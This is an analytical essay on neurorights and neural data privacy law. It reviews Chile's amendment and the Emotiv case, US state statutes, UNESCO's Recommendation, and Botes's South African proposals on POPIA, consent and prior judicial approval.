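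Magee and colleagues would add cognitive biometric data to the sensitive data that existing privacy laws protect. Companies would then need explicit consent for each use, including any reuse for another purpose. For countries without such a law, they propose a minimum standard based on 23 existing ones, covering consent, limits on collection, access and deletion, and security. They also recommend that devices process raw data locally or encrypt them so that the company cannot read them.

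Magee and colleagues still define the data to be protected more narrowly than their argument implies. If data should be protected because they reveal mental states, it should not matter whether a sensor collected them. Yet the definition leaves out search histories and private messages, which can be very revealing, even though Magee and colleagues themselves mention social media as a risk. The definition may also be too wide, because almost any pulse reading could support some guess about a person's mood. They would leave regulators to decide the unclear cases.

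Some critics go further and argue that a privacy right specific to the brain could do harm. Lawmakers have limited time and money, and once they have passed a neuroright they may believe they have dealt with mental privacy. Meanwhile, the phones people carry all day can already pick up signs of Parkinson's disease from typing and of bipolar disorder from the voice.

The best argument for a special right is Ienca and Andorno's point about signals that people cannot filter, but it also applies to a person's pulse and pupils. The prediction of harm is plausible but harder to assess, because it needs evidence that a law about the brain has drawn effort away from other threats. The recent laws provide a little of that evidence.

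### Chile's amendment and *Girardi v Emotiv*

Chile amended its constitution in October 2021 through Law 21.383, which the Neurorights Foundation had lobbied for. The law added a passage to Article 19(1), which already protected life and physical and psychic integrity. The new text requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their life and integrity. It also requires legislation to set the conditions for using technology on people and to "especially protect" brain activity and the information derived from it.

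This is better understood as an extension of an existing right to integrity, although it is usually described as the first constitutional neuroright. It does not mention mental privacy, identity or agency, and it instructs Congress to set the details. The Senate approved a bill to do so, which would regulate all neurotechnology as medical devices, but the legislation was still unfinished in April 2026.

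Critics fear that Chile will go too far. A UN special rapporteur noted concerns that a ban on selling brain data could limit innovation. Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist, has warned that strict rules could keep useful treatment from patients who are conscious but cannot communicate, and so cannot consent.

The amendment reached the Supreme Court in 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, asked the courts to intervene after the headset maker Emotiv kept brain data from a consumer EEG device he had used. The Supreme Court held that such data belonged to the most intimate sphere of the person and needed heightened protection. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data without requiring him to show that anyone had misused it, and told the authorities to prevent further sales of such devices unless they met the constitutional standard.

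Magee and colleagues may overstate the amendment's role when they describe the deletion as a direct consequence of Chile's new legislation. The court also relied on the constitution's older right to privacy, and in the European Union a customer can often have personal data erased under ordinary data protection law. The order about sales is more distinctive, because it applied to devices that other people had not yet bought. But the judgment concerns one man's headset, and Chilean judgments bind only in the case decided. It does not settle what the police may do, or how the law should treat a device that alters the brain.

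### American state laws and UNESCO's Recommendation

American states have instead added neural data to their existing privacy statutes, none of which creates a human right.

Colorado was first, in 2024, when it amended the Colorado Privacy Act to count "biological data", including neural data, as sensitive, so that companies need consent before processing them. The legislature said that neural data can reveal a person's health, emotions and mental states. Magee and colleagues point out that eye tracking can reveal these too. The original bill defined biological data broadly, but after lobbying, the final version covered them only when a company uses them for identification. Magee and colleagues take this limit to apply to the non-neural data. Since the Act treats neural data as a kind of biological data, a company could argue that the limit applies to neural data too. The Act might then not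 cover a headset maker at all if it inferred its customers' moods without using the signal to identify them.

This lends some support to the prediction of harm. Colorado's lawmakers considered a broad category but gave special protection to the brain and little to other signals. But lobbying explains the result at least as well as any fixation on neurotechnology.

California followed in September 2024 by adding neural data to the sensitive information in its Consumer Privacy Act. Before that, the Act protected biometric data only if they could establish someone's identity. Consumers can now tell a company to limit its use of their neural data, which is weaker protection than Colorado's requirement that companies ask first. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. In 2025 Montana extended its genetic privacy law to neurotechnology data,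 and Connecticut added neural data to its general privacy law, effective July 2026.

Other countries have tried wider wording. A 2022 Brazilian proposal and Mexico's Charter of Digital Rights both refer to data obtained "directly or indirectly" from the nervous system, a phrase that might cover some of what a wearable records. Kenya and Armenia define biometric data without requiring that the data be used to identify anyone.

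In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field. Ienca and Farahany were among the experts who wrote its first draft, which included a version of their definition of cognitive biometric data. The Recommendation applies existing human rights to neurotechnology and creates no new ones. Governments must put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done, but it is not a treaty. Its provisions on neural data are not binding, and nobody can sue under it.

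## Botes's work on South African law, 2024 to 2026

South Africa's Constitution of 1996, unlike UNESCO's Recommendation, gives people rights they can enforce in court. Its Bill of Rights protects privacy, freedom of thought and psychological integrity, which covers much of what other texts call mental integrity. Between 2024 and 2026, Botes and several co-authors examined how the Constitution and ordinary statutes could govern neurotechnology.

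### A newspaper article on neural data

In March 2024, while Neuralink was recruiting for its first human trial, Botes and Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, published *Mind matters* in the South African newspaper *Mail & Guardian*. They wanted South Africa's general data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), to class neural data as sensitive.

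Thaldar and Botes return to most of the interests in Botes's 2022 paper. They still write of a right to mental privacy, but they ask for a change to a statute and for ethical guidelines rather than a new human right. The biggest change is on augmentation, where they replace fair access with "cognitive freedom", which lets people use neurotechnology to enhance themselves as long as they respect the rights and wellbeing of others. This freedom would let people buy an implant but would not entitle them to one.

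They also raise a problem of consent in clinical trials. When researchers remove a chip at the end of a trial, the participant returns to her earlier disability, and may feel worse for having briefly escaped it. She needs to understand this before she agrees to the surgery.

The change to POPIA would matter most outside hospitals. South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* prohibits the processing of "special personal information", such as data about health or religious belief, unless an exception applies. Neural data are not on the list. A hospital's EEG recording would almost certainly count as health information, but data from a headset that estimates whether a worker is concentrating might not, because the maker could argue that attention is not a matter of health. The rule on biometric data might not cover the headset either, because the Act defines biometrics as a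 technique of personal identification, and the headset may not be used to identify its wearer.

### Consent and ubuntu

The strongest call for new rights in Botes's South African work came in October 2025, when *Decoding the Brain, Respecting the Person* advocated "sui generis neurorights protections". Botes wrote the paper with Melodie Labuschaigne, Camille Casteleyn, Becky Inkster and Mark Sheppard.

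Most of the article is about consent. The usual consent form is written for a patient who decides alone and reads legal English or Afrikaans with ease, but many South Africans make health decisions with family members or elders. In some isiZulu- and Sesotho-speaking communities, people also believe that ancestral wisdom resides in the head. Someone who believes this may want to consult a spiritual leader or perform a ritual before a researcher attaches electrodes to their head.

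Botes and her co-authors build their alternative on ubuntu, an African ethics in which people become persons through community. Philosophers disagree about what ubuntu values most. Thaddeus Metz locates human dignity in the capacity for communal relationships, and from this Botes and her co-authors infer that consent should be a continuing social process that builds trust. Van Niekerk criticises Metz's account and treats ubuntu as an ideal of personal excellence, so on his view a conversation about consent should help the patient to grow morally. Motsamai Molefe thinks African ethics is fundamentally individualist. In his account, the community helps a person to become good, but the goal is her own moral excellence, and she decides for herself whether to consent.

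Botes and colleagues combine the three in a layered model with communal consultation, moral reflection and free individual choice. The model works well enough when the patient and family agree. But if a woman with epilepsy wants an implant and the elders object, Molefe would leave the choice to her. Metz's account, as they apply it, gives the elders a role but does not specify what a doctor should do.

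The authors want to safeguard individual autonomy, so presumably the patient decides. But they also describe communities where elders judge whether someone is ready to make a morally serious decision, and they see some merit in this despite the risk of paternalism. This is hard to reconcile with cognitive liberty, which is central to their argument.

Their practical proposals are easier to accept. Under tiered consent, a patient decides separately about each use of her neural data. Under dynamic consent, researchers ask her again at intervals, and she can change her mind. She might agree to an EEG for diagnosis, refuse to let anyone sell the recording, and decide a year later whether the hospital may use it to train an algorithm. Withdrawing consent would have little effect once the algorithm had been trained. The authors criticise European law for failing to deal with neural data that have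 become irreversibly part of an AI system, but their own scheme has the same weakness.

Their model is The Lαβ, a research group that includes Inkster and Sheppard. Its participants wear portable EEG equipment while they drum, rap or sing in tongues. Some saw their recordings as sacred and preferred not to interpret them, so the researchers let people choose whether and how to receive results. This shows that flexible consent is workable in a small project, but the paper gives no figures on whether participants understood the research any better.

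Some of their other examples are less reliable. They describe a cancer trial in which an AI tool misread harmless EEG patterns as malignant, but the source they cite is an article on AI in breast cancer care. They also date UNESCO's neurotechnology Recommendation to 2021, although they cite a draft from August 2024. UN News (2025) reported the Recommendation's adoption in November 2025, a month after their article appeared. They may have confused it with UNESCO's work on AI ethics, which CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* dates to 2021.

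### Proposals to change POPIA

The same five authors returned to data law in *Contextualising Mental Privacy in South Africa* (2026), published in *Developing World Bioethics*. They propose classifying neural and mental health data as special personal information under POPIA and requiring explicit consent, limits on collection and stronger security. Anyone who deployed a mental health app or neurotechnology would also have to publish an assessment of its effects on privacy and autonomy.

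They are clearer about consent than they were in 2025. They write that a patient should be able to consult a traditional or religious leader "without compromising personal choice", which settles the disagreement with the elders in her favour.

They are also more careful about culture. They reject the idea that Africans are naturally more open about private matters, pointing to the forced searches and coercive psychiatric treatment that officials imposed on Black South Africans under apartheid. In many South African divination practices, the client at first says nothing about her history. The healer has to reveal it, which also tests whether he is genuine.

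POPIA already protects neural data more than Botes and colleagues suggest. They write that it leaves mental privacy unprotected and offers only limited safeguards when a company infers someone's mental state from other data. But the Act defines personal information as any information relating to an identifiable living person, and its definition of a record includes material derived from recorded information. Neural data and inferences drawn from them therefore already have the Act's ordinary protection, and the amendment would give them its stronger protection.

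The authors contrast their article with "Botes (2025)", which they describe as a study of mental privacy "at a global level". But the Botes (2025) in their reference list is *Regulatory challenges of digital health*, which is about mental health apps in South Africa and discusses neural data in only a few paragraphs. Botes, its sole author, proposes amending the Consumer Protection Act to require apps to get separate consent, which users can withdraw at any time, before sharing mental health data. She does not propose a new human right in that work.

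In the 2025 article, Botes proposed banning the sale of such data unless the company compensated its users, while in the 2026 article she and her co-authors proposed banning it unless users gave explicit consent. Neither rule protects poor users very well. In 2026 Botes and her co-authors warned that people may accept invasive data collection in return for basic services, and someone in that position could easily accept a small payment too.

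### Rights that come too late

In April 2026 Botes and T. Naidoo, a doctoral student at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, argued that South Africa does not need to amend its constitution immediately. They think three sections of the Bill of Rights already reach the harms that worry neurorights campaigners:

- **Section 12(2)** protects bodily and psychological integrity, including control over one's body and freedom from medical experiments without informed consent.
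- **Section 14** protects privacy. In *Bernstein v Bester* (1996), the Constitutional Court held that this protection grows stronger as information becomes more intimate, and Botes and Naidoo put mental data in the most intimate category.
- **Section 15** protects conscience, religion, thought, belief and opinion. South African courts consider international law when they interpret the Bill of Rights, so they could read the forum internum into this section.

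Botes and Naidoo are predicting what courts would do. They cite no South African case on neurotechnology and acknowledge that the case law on psychological integrity is underdeveloped, so they argue from cases about the body. In *S v Orrie*, a court recognised that taking a suspect's blood for DNA profiling intrudes on privacy, though the state may be able to justify it. In *Minister of Safety and Security v Xaba*, a court held that ordinary police powers could not justify cutting evidence out of a suspect's body. A compulsory headset is less physically invasive than either procedure, but it might reveal more.

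Botes and Naidoo's appeal to the forum internum conflicts with their own proposal. International law protects that inner sphere absolutely, but they would let a judge approve some intrusions under section 36 of the Constitution, which allows the state to limit rights where it can justify doing so. If a suspect's reaction to a photograph belongs to the forum internum, no judge should be able to authorise the police to extract it. Privacy and psychological integrity are a better foundation for a system of warrants.

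Botes and Naidoo's main complaint is that South African law mostly intervenes after the police or a company has learned what is in someone's mind. A court can then exclude the evidence or award damages, but it cannot make them forget. Botes and Naidoo want an independent body to approve the riskiest uses beforehand. They credit Chile with this approach, although Chile had yet to pass the law that would put it into practice.

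This argument does not depend on the brain being special. The police cannot undo the search of a house either, which is one reason for requiring a warrant. That makes the proposal easier to accept, since it extends what courts already do. It also means that a new right to mental privacy would not solve the problem, because it would come just as late if a person could use it only at trial.

Botes and Naidoo overstate how late the law acts in two of their three examples. In one, police investigating a robbery ask a public hospital for a patient's EEG. The National Health Act already forbids the hospital to release it without the patient's written consent, a court order or some other legal basis. Botes and Naidoo reasonably object that the order might be too broad, but that doesn't show that the law acts too late.

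In the other, a company sells schools a headset that claims to measure attention. Botes and Naidoo say that POPIA might allow this even for children. They do not mention that POPIA prohibits processing a child's personal information unless an exception applies, such as consent from a parent or another competent person. The law does impose a check in advance here, though not on whether the headset works.

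### Eye tracking at an identity parade

The remaining example is the most persuasive, and it involves no brain recording. At an identity parade, the police show a suspect a set of photographs while software tracks his eyes. If he looks longer at one face, perhaps the victim's, they treat this as evidence that he recognises it.

Under present law, the police might first argue that POPIA does not apply. Section 6 of the Act excludes criminal investigations by public bodies, but only "to the extent that adequate safeguards have been established in legislation" for the information. Botes and Naidoo leave out this condition. They say that no statute requires a judge to approve such eye tracking in advance. If so, the police might struggle to show that adequate safeguards exist, and POPIA could still apply.

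That would help the suspect less than it seems, because POPIA allows a public body to process personal information without consent where necessary to properly perform a public law duty. The police would say that investigating crime is such a duty. They would have to act reasonably and collect only what they needed, but they would decide at the time whether they were doing so.

The Criminal Procedure Act of 1977 normally requires a warrant for a search or seizure. But eye-tracking software takes nothing from a person, and the police could call its use observation or an interview technique. South African courts have not settled whether using it would count as a search.

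So the first judge to consider the matter may be the one at the suspect's trial. Section 35(5) of the Constitution requires a court to exclude evidence only if the police violated a right in the Bill of Rights to get it and admitting it would make the trial unfair or otherwise harm the administration of justice. This means a court could find that the police had violated the suspect's privacy and still admit the result. Even if the court excluded the result, the police would still know what they had learned. A suspect they never charged would have no trial at which to object.

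Under Botes and Naidoo's proposal, the police would have to show a judge before the parade that the test was necessary, proportionate and scientifically reliable, and that no less intrusive method would do. Reliability would probably be the hardest to show, because a man's gaze may linger on a face that is striking, that looks like a friend's, or that he recognises as the victim's from the news. If the judge approved the test, the order would specify the device and the procedure, and limit the test's duration and the police's use of the result. The police would have to keep full records and delete the data after a fixed period.

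If the police ran the test without an order, the suspect would again have to rely on section 35(5), though a violation would be much easier to prove. Enforcing the requirement for prior approval therefore still depends on that later remedy. Prior approval also leaves open whether he could refuse the test as self-incrimination, a question Ienca and Andorno could not decide for recorded memories.

The proposal's scope is less clear. Botes and Naidoo first suggest a rule for any method that accesses, infers, predicts or shapes mental content. Taken literally, this would include a detective watching a suspect's face to infer what they are thinking. They later require prior approval only in coercive or high-risk settings, such as criminal investigations, compulsory psychiatric assessment and monitoring at work. This is more realistic, but it would still include the detective, because criminal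 investigations are one of those settings.

The World Economic Forum's council on neurotechnology (2025) also favoured rules that do not depend on the type of device, and added that such rules need specific criteria for when collecting data amounts to inferring a mental state. The closest Botes and Naidoo come to such criteria is their definition of neural data, which includes data derived indirectly from the nervous system if the data can still support inferences about a person's mental state or behaviour. This definition excludes very little, since the nervous system controls every movement of the eyes and face.

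### How far her position has changed

In 2022 Botes wanted human rights law to recognise new rights. In 2026 she and Naidoo warned against doing so prematurely, giving rights inflation as one reason, as Bublitz had. The positions differ partly because the 2022 paper was about international law, whereas the 2026 article is about a single modern constitution that names psychological integrity and that courts enforce. Someone could consistently want new rights in international law and think them unnecessary under such a constitution.

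This does not explain the contrast with the October 2025 article, because that article was also about South Africa. Joint authorship may explain some of it. The 2025 article had five authors, who each wrote parts of the first draft, and the 2026 article was part of Naidoo's doctoral research. But Botes prepared the final version of the 2025 article, so she almost certainly knew about its call for sui generis protections.

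The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests. In 2025 Botes and colleagues asked for an amendment to POPIA and guidelines on handling brain data, much as Thaldar and Botes had in 2024, but did not draft a new constitutional right. By January 2026, when *Developing World Bioethics* accepted their second article, the same five authors were calling the Constitution's provisions "fertile ground" for a wider reading of existing rights. Botes and Naidoo submitted their article about a week later. They cite neither the 2022 paper nor the 2025 one and do not discuss any change of mind.

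They also accept that an explicit right to mental privacy could later become justified if existing rights systematically give too little protection against neural inference, cognitive profiling or the manipulation of behaviour. They do not say what would show this. A Constitutional Court ruling that section 14 does not cover inferences from a suspect's gaze would be strong evidence. An absence of cases would be much harder to interpret, because people may never discover that an employer or the police have been inferring their mental states, and so may never sue.
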